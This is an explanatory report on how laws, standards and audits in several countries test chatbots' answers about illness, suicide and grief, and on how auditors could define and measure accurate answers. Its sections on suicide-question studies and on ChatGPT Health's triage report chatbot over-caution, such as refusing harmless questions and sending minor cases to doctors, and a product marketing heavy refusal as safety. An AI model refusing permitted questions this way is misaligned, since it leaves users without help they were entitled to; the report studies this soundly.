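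It also left out the people at greatest risk. None of the volunteers had reported being at risk of self-harm, and Unpacked is not meant for patients with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia or eating disorders. Limbic has a detector for messages that suggest suicidal thoughts or a danger to others. It scored 0.69 on F1, which combines the share of dangerous messages caught with the share of alarms that were justified. A detector with 69% on both would get that score. Limbic also has other safeguards, including the clinicians.

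Excluding suicidal patients is prudent for a new device. But general assistants have no such exclusions, so the conversations that most need checking happen on products the FDA does not review.

Some states regulate chatbots through rules on who may practise medicine or therapy. Illinois banned AI-provided therapy in August 2025, Steptoe reports, and Rhode Island followed in June 2026. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May for practising medicine without a licence, alleging that its chatbots posed as psychiatrists. A court can apply such rules without deciding whether any particular answer was accurate.

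### The FDA's proposed tests

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with a much fuller account of how the agency might test these products. Few regulators have come this close to describing a response audit, but the paper is neither guidance nor a proposed rule, and it doesn't address whether the FDA would need new legal powers.

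The FDA would first rate each function by how strongly it directs the user and how serious a wrong output would be. In the agency's examples, reported in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), advice about hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low and advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high, although both only provide information. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an answer less directive.

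The manufacturer would then test the finished product, as users will meet it, in up to ten areas chosen to suit its use and risk. Several of them would belong in any audit of sensitive domains:

- whether the chatbot recognises danger and escalates in time, including late in a long conversation;
- whether it knows current guidelines, drug interactions and the needs of special groups;
- whether it admits uncertainty, since false confidence counts as a safety failure;
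- whether its answers hold up when testers repeat or rephrase a question;
- whether it serves people of different dialects and reading levels equally well.

Excessive caution also counts as an error, so a chatbot would fail part of the test if it refused questions within its scope or sent everyone to the emergency department. Those who judge disputed answers, whether people or language models, should be independent of both the device maker and the developer of the underlying model.

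The next step is confirmation in more realistic conditions. The five methods for this range from running the product on old patient data to a prospective clinical study, though not every device would need the clinical study. After release, the manufacturer might repeat the original tests, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for drift.

According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA does not say which generative AI functions count as devices or how much evidence it would expect at each level of risk.

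The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this approach, which would benefit its clients. It argues that a trial before release tests only one version of a product in one group of people, whereas monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Abrams had attacked the same approach at the 2025 meeting, saying that the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates problems later. Innolitics' argument is persuasive for a gradual decline in the quality of dietary advice, but much weaker for suicide, where monitoring can reveal a failure only after the chatbot has missed someone at risk.

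The FDA had received more than 500 comments by early November, and *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that they offered conflicting advice. Binding policy could take years. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and key guidance only years later.

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also starts from the maker's purpose. It wrote in 2023 that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims, but probably is one if a developer adapts or directs it to medical use. For mental health software, the MHRA also considers how much the product does, so it treats a page of fixed self-help advice more lightly than a program that tailors treatment to a user's symptoms. Makers of the lowest-risk devices can declare their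 own compliance, while an approved outside body must assess the others. Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have also had stronger duties to monitor devices in use and report serious incidents. A general assistant that answers a question about an overdose still falls outside these rules if its maker makes no medical claims.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by use. It bans a few practices, including manipulating people or exploiting their age or disability in ways likely to cause significant harm. It imposes heavy duties on "high-risk" uses and requires chatbots in general to disclose that they are machines.

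Providers of high-risk systems must test them before release against accuracy measures and thresholds that the providers have set in advance. They must also achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, state that level in the instructions, and monitor performance after release. The list of stand-alone high-risk uses includes hiring, exam marking and the triage of emergency patients, but not ordinary conversations about illness, suicide or grief. A therapy chatbot can still be high risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess. ChatGPT, used as a general assistant, is not high risk. For most stand-alone high-risk uses, the provider carries out its own assessment.

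These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on July 27 delayed them, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council statement, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products. The delay doesn't cover the duty to disclose that a chatbot is a machine, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator. The amendments also give the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for general-purpose models, a larger role in enforcement, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes.

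The developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty under the Act to evaluate their models and reduce "systemic" risks. Most of the leading companies have agreed to meet this duty by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, though Meta refused to sign it. Before releasing a model, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators examine it for systemic risks, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for evaluators and found none. After release, they must give independent evaluators free access to the model for further research.

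Every signatory must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, large cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. The code defines harmful manipulation as attempts to influence large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, which does not clearly cover a chatbot that encourages a depressed teenager's suicidal thoughts. Signatories must also consider other risks to public health and report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to mental health. An outside evaluator could therefore test conversations about suicide under the code, but the code does not specifically require it.

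### The EU's yearly audits now reach ChatGPT

The Digital Services Act is the closest European equivalent of California's audit. It regulates online platforms and search engines, and Article 37 requires the largest, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to pay for an independent audit every year. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission added ChatGPT to this group as a "very large online search engine". It is the first generative AI service subject to the Act's strictest rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) puts its user count at more than three times the threshold.

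OpenAI must comply by the end of December 2026 according to PPC Land, or in January 2027 according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). The law allows four months from the company's notification, which accounts for the small difference. The first audit should be due around the start of 2028, a year before California's. OpenAI must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, but may remove confidential material.

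The Article 37 auditor examines whether the company has met its duties, above all the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. Those risks expressly include harm to public health, to minors and to "physical and mental well-being". The company must assess them every year, and also before it introduces a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. The company's own assessment of a new feature is the only check before release. The auditor can demand data and explanations, test the company's systems, and give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is negative or has comments, the company has a month to explain what it will do about the auditor's recommendations.

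This is still mainly a controls audit. An auditor could hardly judge whether OpenAI has dealt with risks to mental well-being without reading some conversations, but the law does not specify how many, or what a good answer would be. It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the word "search" covers. It easily covers a question about a medicine's side effects answered from several websites, but does not easily cover a long conversation about a dead parent in which the chatbot consults no website. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect many such questions to be answered only as the Commission's supervision proceeds. A companion app with two million European users is not subject to the audit, however risky its conversations are.

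### China's rules on human-like AI

China has a national regulation specifically for chatbots that imitate people and form emotional ties with users. Five government bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued it on April 10, 2026, and it took effect on July 15, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). It applies to services based on how they behave, so a company cannot avoid it by making no medical claims.

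According to GMT8 Press (2026), providers must set safety requirements for a service's deployment, operation, upgrades and closure, build safeguards alongside its functions, and keep monitoring and assessing risks. Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services* classifies Article 10 of the measures as a design requirement.

The December 2025 draft was more specific about who had to undergo a security assessment, setting the threshold at one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to Techdatorom (2025). It would also have required a human to take over when a user spoke explicitly of suicide. These provisions come from the draft, though commentators often present them as law.

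China also has older rules for public generative AI services that come close to making a test of answers a condition of release. Services that can influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. A technical document of February 2024, which later became the basis of a national standard, sets out how providers should test for this. They must draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 covering 31 kinds of risk, and 90% of the answers must be acceptable. To limit over-caution, the model may refuse no more than 5% of a separate set of questions that it ought to answer. For uses with high safety needs, including medical information and psychological counselling, the risks include answers that are seriously inaccurate and answers that contain no grave error but do not help the user.

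One government has already set a sample size, a pass mark and a limit on refusals, which many Western critics of audits regard as premature. Its rules would need changes before being adopted elsewhere. The first category of risk is political, and the government wants chatbots to refuse some questions that an honest assistant should answer. The 90% pass mark would also allow 100 bad answers in 1,000, so if the sample contained 20 questions on suicide, a chatbot could fail all of them and still pass. The provider may run the tests itself or hire someone else.

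### British and Australian online safety rules

Britain's Online Safety Act was written for social networks and search engines. Ofcom, the regulator, said in November 2024 that the Act covers a chatbot that lets users share its output with one another, searches several websites, or can produce pornography. A companion chatbot that met none of these conditions fell outside the Act, and in February 2026 the government announced that it would bring all chatbots under the duties on illegal content. Services covered by the Act must assess the risk that users will encounter illegal material, including encouragement of suicide, and reassess it before any significant change. Services that children are likely to use must protect them from content that promotes self-harm or eating disorders. Ofcom can make a company accept an inspection by an outside expert, but the Act does not require a yearly audit.

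Australia has gone further on companion chatbots. Industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require their operators to keep children away from sexual content and from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, which can require checking users' ages. The eSafety Commissioner enforces the codes and can demand information from companies. The rules in both countries concern harmful material, so a chatbot that gives a confident but wrong answer about a child's fever does not break them.

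### Voluntary standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a generative AI profile in July 2024 as a companion to its general framework for managing AI risk. The profile covers twelve risks. One is "confabulation", NIST's word for false model output that sounds confident, and another includes excessive reliance on AI and emotional entanglement with it. NIST suggests more than 200 actions, including testing before release, monitoring afterwards and using independent assessors. These actions are voluntary, and NIST does not check whether companies follow them. An auditor could use the profile as a list of topics to ask about, but it sets no pass mark.

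ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, involves outside inspection. It describes a management system for AI made up of policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments, records and a process for correcting faults. An accredited body can certify a company against it, usually for three years with yearly visits in between. Anthropic announced such a certificate in January 2025. The certificate shows that a company has an orderly way of managing AI risks, including the risks it has chosen to address. The certifier has no duty to test the company's chatbot, so certification does not establish that the chatbot gives good advice to, for example, someone who has just left a violent partner.

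### Illinois and the laboratories' own frameworks

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, Illinois's law requiring yearly audits of leading AI developers, on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), or on July 7, according to another law firm's account, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026). The audit requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028, and covers developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. Only the state's Attorney General can seek penalties, which reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

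LegiScan's *IL SB0315* summarises an Illinois law that requires a developer to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and to issue a transparency report before it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. An auditor then checks whether the developer complies. Akerman, a law firm, describes the law as intentionally modest and cites help with building a weapon of mass destruction as an example of the risks it covers.

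The definitions of those risks all but exclude suicide and bad medical advice. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois definitions closely track those in SB 53, California's 2025 law on the same subject. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and the risk involves such things as weapons, cyberattacks or a model that escapes its developer's control. Separate suicides would not meet that test, even if a chatbot contributed to a thousand of them.

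The laboratories' own safety frameworks address similar dangers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has concentrated on weapons and on AI that can automate AI research. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, but the addition concerns models powerful enough to change beliefs and behaviour in ways that cause severe harm on a large scale. None of these frameworks makes a release depend on how the model answers a bereaved or suicidal user.

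The companies cover those conversations in their ordinary product testing. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for new models, which already covered suicide and self-harm. Anthropic publishes results on suicide and self-harm in the reports that accompany its models. Both companies test each new model's answers before release, which is more than most of the laws here require. But each company chooses its own questions and pass mark, and can change either.

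### The frameworks compared

| Framework | Chatbots covered | Before release | After release | Who checks | Accuracy of sensitive answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US device law | Those with a medical purpose | Evidence of safety and effectiveness, unless exempt | Incident reports; monitoring for some devices | FDA | Yes, within the intended use |
| UK device law | Those with a medical purpose | Evidence suited to the risk class | Monitoring and incident reports | Maker or approved body; MHRA | Yes, within the intended use |
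| EU AI Act, high-risk rules (from 2027 and 2028) | Listed uses and some medical devices | Tests against preset thresholds | Monitoring and incident reports | Often the provider; an outside body for devices | Yes, but few chatbots qualify |
| EU code of practice | The most powerful models of its signatories | Outside evaluation, with exceptions | Monitoring and researcher access | Independent evaluators; AI Office | Not specifically |
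| EU Digital Services Act | ChatGPT, as a search engine | Company's risk assessment for critical new features | Yearly risk assessment and audit | Independent auditor; Commission | Only as part of risks to health and well-being |
| China | Public generative AI; extra rules for human-like services | Security assessment for many services | Monitoring and risk assessment | Provider or contractor; state regulators | Partly, for medical and counselling uses |
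| UK and Australian online safety rules | Depends on functions and content | Risk assessment | Reassessment after changes | Ofcom; eSafety Commissioner | No, only harmful material |
| NIST profile | Any, by choice | Suggested tests | Suggested monitoring | Nobody | Suggested, with no pass mark |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any, by choice | Management procedures | Yearly visits | Accredited certifier | No |
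| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier models of large developers | Transparency report | Yearly audit from 2028 | Independent auditor | No |
| Laboratories' frameworks | The company's own models | Tests for catastrophic risks | Varies | Mostly the company | No, left to product testing |

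## Deciding what counts as an accurate answer

Few of the laws and standards compared above define accuracy for answers about illness, suicide or grief, so an auditor who wants to test such answers has to write a definition first. It is not enough for every statement in an answer to be true, because some dangerous answers contain only true statements.

### Six parts of an accurate answer

Suppose a woman in Manchester mentions to a chatbot that she started taking propranolol for anxiety last week. Later in the same conversation, she writes that she has asthma, has used her reliever inhaler four times this evening and is still wheezing. The chatbot replies:

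> Asthma symptoms often get worse at night. Anxiety can make breathlessness feel worse, and sitting upright and breathing slowly can help. Most flare-ups settle with treatment. If you often need your reliever, ask your doctor to review your medicines. In the United States, the emergency number is 911.

Every sentence is true, yet the answer fails on five of the six things an auditor should mark:

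| Part | What the auditor asks | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| True statements | Is each factual claim correct? | Pass |
| No dangerous omission | Does the answer include what anyone in this situation needs to stay safe? | Fail: it doesn't warn her that a reliever that has stopped working is a danger sign |
| Confidence that fits the evidence | Is the answer only as sure as the facts allow? | Fail: it reassures her about most flare-ups without admitting that it can't tell how bad hers is |
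| Correct urgency | Does it tell her how soon to get help? | Fail: it suggests a routine review, and she needs emergency care now |
| Working local referral | Can she reach the service it names? | Fail: it gives an American number to someone in Manchester |
| Fit to what the user has disclosed | Does it take account of what she wrote earlier? | Fail: propranolol can narrow the airways of people with asthma |

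The omission and the failure to fit the answer to the user look alike, but they need separate marks because an operator would fix them in different ways. Anyone whose reliever has stopped working needs the warning, so a chatbot that leaves it out will probably endanger other users too. The propranolol matters only to this user, and a chatbot that ignores it may be losing track of long conversations.

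*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen errors that language models make in medicine, most of which fit this scheme. For example, wrong doses and invented studies are false statements, and recommending a drug that is unsafe for the particular patient is a failure of fit. The list omits referrals that don't work, although these are common. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* describes a test of 29 chatbots in which most offered emergency resources to users at risk of suicide but often could not give accurate information about those resources.

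A good mark on one part shouldn't cancel a bad mark on another. VERA-MH, the suicide-risk evaluation, rates chatbots on five dimensions, including whether they detect a possible risk and whether they guide the user to human care. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* explains that the most severe fault sets the rating on each dimension, so kind sentences can't make up for a harmful one.

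### Choosing a reference standard

The simplest reference standard is an official fact. For example, an auditor can check a crisis line's number by looking it up on the service's website and calling it.

Questions about treatment or urgency usually call for a clinical guideline, in which a professional body has already weighed the evidence. Guidelines are rarely written as answers to the questions patients ask, so somebody has to adapt them. For *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, researchers built a reference framework covering each of 60 questions about nerve pain in diabetes. They scored answers separately for accuracy, safety, agreement with guidelines, and how easily a patient could read and act on them.

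Where no guideline applies, the auditor needs a panel of experts. Many panels use the Delphi method, in which members vote separately, see how the group voted and vote again, aiming for a level of agreement fixed in advance. Voting separately makes it harder for the most senior member to decide the outcome. *From Divergent Guidelines to Delphi-Ready Items*, a tutorial that uses penile cancer as its example, recommends independent members from several disciplines who disclose conflicts of interest before they join, and suggests involving patient advocates where relevant. In an audit, a clinician paid to advise the operator should not sit on the panel.

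An expert panel leaves much more to the auditor's discretion than an official fact does, because the auditor picks the members, so it makes sense to use one only for questions that facts and guidelines cannot settle. The auditor should also fix the standard before anyone reads the chatbot's answers. Language models write persuasively, and an expert who reads a fluent answer first may believe it is what any good doctor would have written.

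### When guidance conflicts, changes or runs out

Farrow and colleagues cite as an error an answer that sets a blood pressure target of 135/85 instead of 130/80. American guidelines use 130/80, but in England the national guideline body, NICE, has set 135/85 as the target for most adults under 80 who take their readings at home. The auditor should therefore mark an answer against the guidance of the user's own country.

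If the user hasn't revealed which country they are in, the chatbot should ask or cover the likely ones. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversation in which Claude Opus 5 gave a user with suicidal thoughts the crisis lines for the United States and Britain, and a website for finding help elsewhere. That seems a sensible answer when the user's location is unknown.

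Experts in one country can also disagree, in which case the auditor can accept a range of answers. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency for half their cases, including a suspected blood clot in the leg. They also set a floor, the least urgent advice they considered safe, so the range allowed for disagreement without accepting a dangerous answer.

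Guidelines change, so the auditor should record the edition and date of each one and grade answers against the version in force on the day of the test. An operator might fairly ask for a few weeks to update the chatbot after a revision, but not if the old advice has turned out to be dangerous.

Some questions have no correct answer. Suppose a widower writes that he still sets a place at the table for his wife, eight months after her death, and asks whether this is normal. Even the diagnostic manuals differ. The American Psychiatric Association's manual does not allow a diagnosis of prolonged grief disorder in an adult until a year after the death, while the World Health Organization's classification allows one after six months. He is probably not asking about a diagnosis anyway, and either a warm reply or a short, practical one might help him.

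An auditor can still mark part of a chatbot's answer to a grieving user. Telling the user that healthy grief ends within six months would be false, and if the user mentions having stopped eating, the chatbot should respond to that. The auditor can describe the rest of the answer without marking it. *A Checklist for Trustworthy, Safe, and User-Friendly Mental Health Chatbots* (Haran, Thatikonda et al., 2026) tested its checklist on the therapy chatbot Woebot and found empathy hard to assess. That is a good reason to keep empathy out of any verdict that could block a release.

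Guidance on conversations about suicide also doesn't cover what a chatbot should do after the first referral. Nepal and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. Every chatbot recommended outside help at first, and the simulated user then declined it up to ten times. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped recommending help after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten.

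Neither pattern is clearly right. Nepal and colleagues think dropping the subject after one refusal is hard to justify, but they also found that Gemini 3.7 Flash, though persistent, rarely asked whether the user was safe, while the Claude models asked in nearly every reply. The researchers call the proper response to a refusal an open question, so for now an auditor could report such figures but would struggle to say how many reminders are correct.

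### Rating the questions by risk

Ryan McBain of RAND, an American research institute, and his colleagues used clinicians' judgement as their standard in a study published in August 2025. They wrote 30 questions about suicide, ranging from requests for national statistics to questions that someone planning an attempt might ask. Three psychiatrists and ten psychologists then rated on a five-point scale how risky it would be to answer each question directly.

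In October 2024, the researchers put every question 100 times to each of GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT answered high risk questions about suicide, new study finds*. They recorded which of the 9,000 responses answered directly. If the chatbots' responses were in line with the clinicians' risk ratings, direct answers would become rarer as the ratings rose.

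Except at the extremes, chatbots hardly distinguished between levels of risk in questions about suicide, according to *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review by Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026). None of the chatbots answered the riskiest questions directly, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the safest. Between those extremes, ChatGPT gave direct answers to 78% of high-risk questions and 73% of low-risk ones, according to *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (Psychiatric News, 2025). Claude's odds of answering directly were twice ChatGPT's. Gemini's were less than a tenth of ChatGPT's, and it declined even some harmless questions about statistics.

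The test is easy to repeat and provides a standard where no guideline exists. But the clinicians rated the questions, and nobody checked whether the answers were correct. The test therefore counts a direct answer with the wrong statistics the same as one with the right statistics, and a flat refusal the same as a careful reply that withholds dangerous details and asks whether the user is safe.

Cantor, Huang and colleagues, a team that includes McBain, repeated the test on five newer chatbots in March 2026 and reported the results in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (2026). They concede that directness is "a coarse safety proxy". Two of the 30 questions ask for advice about suicidal thoughts, and Grok's consumer website never answered either one directly in 200 attempts. That is a perfect result if fewer direct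 answers are treated as safer, but the researchers consider it clinically appropriate to answer such a question directly with crisis resources.

A company can also use the test to make a very cautious product look good. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for Slingshot AI, compared the company's chatbot Ash with three GPT-5 models on the same questions. Ash answered 11% of the time, against 54% to 68% for the others, and they present this as evidence that Ash is safer. But Ash gave direct answers to only 5% of the questions in the lowest risk category. A therapy chatbot may have reason to avoid statistics, but clinicians rated most of its responses to those questions as over-caution errors.

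### Listing what a good answer contains

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, sets a much more detailed standard. For its 5,000 health conversations, 262 physicians wrote criteria for judging the chatbot's next reply. A reply gains points for content the physicians wanted, such as advice to call an ambulance, and loses points for content they considered harmful. An automated grader checks the reply against each criterion. A 2026 successor, HealthBench Professional, also uses criteria written by clinicians.

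This method can cover nearly all of the six parts, because the physician can see the conversation and require a particular warning or question. But physicians can list only what they expect. Farrow and colleagues tested this by taking answers from OpenAI's o3 model and having another model insert one medical error into each. They then scored both versions against the same criteria. Twelve clinical reviewers checked 117 of the pairs, and in 80% of their reviews they judged the error serious enough to change a diagnosis or treatment.

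Unsafe answers often scored the same as safe ones on HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and a third benchmark. In one example, an answer with a dose a hundred times too high scored the same as the safe answer. A reply that recommends the right drug at a lethal dose can still meet a criterion that requires only the right drug.

Criteria that name specific facts catch more errors. In a separate experiment on 490 pairs of correct and false answers, Farrow and colleagues removed the fact-checking criteria from the most detailed lists. Among the hardest pairs, the share in which both answers received the same score rose from under 4% to 39%. Adding criteria for known kinds of error helped, as did automatically checking each claim against outside sources, but both methods also flagged some of the original answers. An auditor who uses physicians' criteria therefore still needs someone to read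 the answers for errors that nobody anticipated.

Farrow and colleagues also cite research showing that training a model to score well on such criteria can make its answers more complete but less factual. This is a particular danger if the test is compulsory.

### Judging advice on urgency

OpenAI developed ChatGPT Health alongside HealthBench, a benchmark that includes emergencies. It launched the service on January 7, 2026, and two days later Ramaswamy and colleagues, most of them at Mount Sinai in New York, began an outside test. They wrote two versions of 30 medical situations, one with symptoms only and one that added findings such as test results. They also varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to care, and whether a friend or relative had played the problem down. This produced 960 responses.

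In each response, the chatbot had to choose one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department. Three physicians set the correct level, working from 85 guideline citations and their own expertise. For half the cases they accepted only one level, and the researchers reported the errors on these cases in each direction:

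- **Misses:** of 64 responses to emergencies, 33 (52%) advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.
- **Over-caution errors:** of 128 responses to problems suited to home care, 83 (65%) advised seeing a doctor, though none sent the patient to the emergency department.

An asthma case much like the Manchester woman's accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In one response, the chatbot correctly identified a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign that the patient was not breathing well enough, but then explained it away.

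The 52% figure shows a serious fault but does not estimate how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in ordinary use. The main test contained only two emergencies, the asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. In an additional test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, the chatbot missed none in 128 responses. Combining the two sets lowers the miss rate to 17%. The three physicians who set the standard were also among the study's authors. This is common in research, but an external audit should keep those roles separate.

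The over-caution figure was 95% when the chatbot had only the symptoms and 34% when it also had the findings. In the sore throat case, the chatbot usually recommended checking the patient for a bacterial infection, but stopped doing so once a negative test was included. The physicians' standard was the same for both versions, although a little extra caution seems reasonable when the test result is missing. A standard for urgency should account for what the user has disclosed, as the sixth part of accuracy requires.

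Ramaswamy and colleagues also examined when the service displayed its banner for a suicide crisis line. In one case, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the patient described only his thoughts and symptoms, but in none of 16 when the researchers added normal laboratory results, which had no bearing on how much danger he was in.

### Why one accuracy score misleads

Figures from Ramaswamy and colleagues imply that ChatGPT Health chose the correct level of care 66% of the time in cases with one right answer. That percentage doesn't separate errors that would leave people untreated from errors that would send them to a doctor unnecessarily.

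Two chatbots can have the same accuracy score but make very different mistakes. If 20 of 1,000 conversations involve an emergency, a chatbot that never raises the alarm is right 980 times, so it is 98% accurate even though it misses every emergency. A chatbot that catches all 20 but also sends 20 healthy people to hospital is 98% accurate too.

An operator can often make a chatbot's advice less likely to be too urgent, but more likely to be not urgent enough, or the reverse, by changing how readily it recommends urgent care. A similar shift occurred in symptom checkers, the apps people used for such advice before chatbots. *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* compares 11 apps from 2015 with 17 from 2020. The earlier group gave advice that was too urgent 110 times and not urgent enough 39 times. By 2020 the counts were 131 and 118. The newer apps treated minor problems as emergencies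 less often, but failed to recognise real emergencies more often.

Missing an emergency is usually a worse error than over-caution, because it can kill. But minor problems are far more common than emergencies, so over-caution affects more people, some of whom will pay for a visit they didn't need or stop believing the warnings. Over-caution can also deprive people of help in a crisis. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* cites a study in which only 4% of responses to suicide-related questions contained evidence-based prevention content, which may mean that chatbots have become too cautious. The audit's pass mark determines how many errors of each kind to allow. ChatGPT Health had high rates of both, so it would have to get better at telling serious cases from minor ones, not just become more or less cautious.

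Even separate error rates need explaining. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review, found miss rates from 2% to 17%, and the lowest may be partly due to a stricter definition that counted only harmful misses. Averages can also hide a cluster of failures. In *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events*, a symptom checker gave the right advice in 91% of 390 trials, but all 25 misses came from four cases. Two of those cases involved children who were unusually thirsty or urinating a lot, and the app underestimated the urgency in all seven trials of each.

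### What researchers should disclose

Readers can't judge a test of a chatbot unless the testers explain what they did, and many have not. In *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*, Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025) reviewed 137 early studies and found that fewer than 40% reported key details such as the date of the questions. In response, they developed the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART) using a Delphi survey of 531 people and a panel of 48. Six journals published it simultaneously.

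CHART has 12 items, divided into 39 smaller ones. Among other things, it asks researchers to report:

- the exact model and version, and how they reached it;
- who wrote the questions, when and where they asked them, and the full text of questions and responses;
- the reference standard, the number and background of the people who applied it, and whether those people knew which chatbot they were marking;
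- how they chose the sample size;
- how wrong answers differed from the standard, and whether any response was harmful, biased or misleading;
- their funding and conflicts of interest.

How auditors access a chatbot can greatly change the result. Cantor and colleagues found that chatbots directly answered the riskiest questions 25% of the time through the programming interfaces that developers use, but only 5% of the time on consumer websites. An audit report would be very hard to interpret if it didn't state which kind of access was used.

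Huo and colleagues acknowledge that CHART does not measure a study's quality. Researchers can comply fully while using a poor reference standard, though readers will be able to see that it is poor. Auditors could adopt most of the list unchanged, but publishing every question would let operators train their chatbots on the test. An auditor who plans to reuse the questions would do better to publish the reference standard and keep some questions secret.

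## Building the test conversations

Once an auditor has a reference standard, they need conversations to apply it to. There are five ways to get them:

| Method | What it reveals | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single questions | How the chatbot answers when it has all the facts at once | Very little, since a program can send the questions | Follow-up questions and anything that changes during a conversation |
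| Scripted dialogues | How the chatbot handles a fixed series of messages | Experts' time to write the script | Users who react to what the chatbot writes |
| Simulated users | Failures that build up over several turns, with many kinds of user | Computing, and experts to write profiles and check results | Whatever the simulating model gets wrong about people |
| Human participants | Whether people reach the right decision with the chatbot's help | Recruitment, payment and ethical review | The fear and pain of a real emergency |
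| Real conversations | What users ask and how they put it | Privacy safeguards and a great deal of reading | Versions that nobody has used yet |

### Single questions

A single question is easy to repeat, but small choices in how the tester asks it can change the result. Ramaswamy and colleagues got their 52% miss rate for ChatGPT Health in a test that told the chatbot to rely only on the message, barred it from asking questions, and made it rate the urgency with a letter.

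Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much such instructions matter. They gave each of five models an asthma emergency 25 times to answer in its own words and 25 times to answer by choosing a letter. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care every time it answered in its own words, but never when it had to choose a letter. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash had nearly the same results, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

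A second experiment, on Ramaswamy and colleagues' own cases, had the opposite result. On the four emergency cases, six models gave advice that was not urgent enough 17% of the time under the original instructions, but 50% of the time when they answered a more natural message in their own words. In every free-text miss, the model advised same-day care. The four-level scale has no level for that, so the automated graders marked it as "within 24 to 48 hours". Many free-text answers also made the advice depend on something the patient should check or report, which is reasonable in a conversation but hard to score in a test that ends after one reply.

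Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, so they haven't shown that the 52% figure is wrong for that product. But a miss rate from a single format partly reflects that format, so an auditor who uses single questions should run the same cases in at least two formats and report each result.

Single questions also don't test whether a chatbot would ask for a missing fact. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's own account matched the one they finally accepted. Drawing out that account takes skill, and a test that supplies all the facts at the start does not measure that skill.

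### Scripted dialogues

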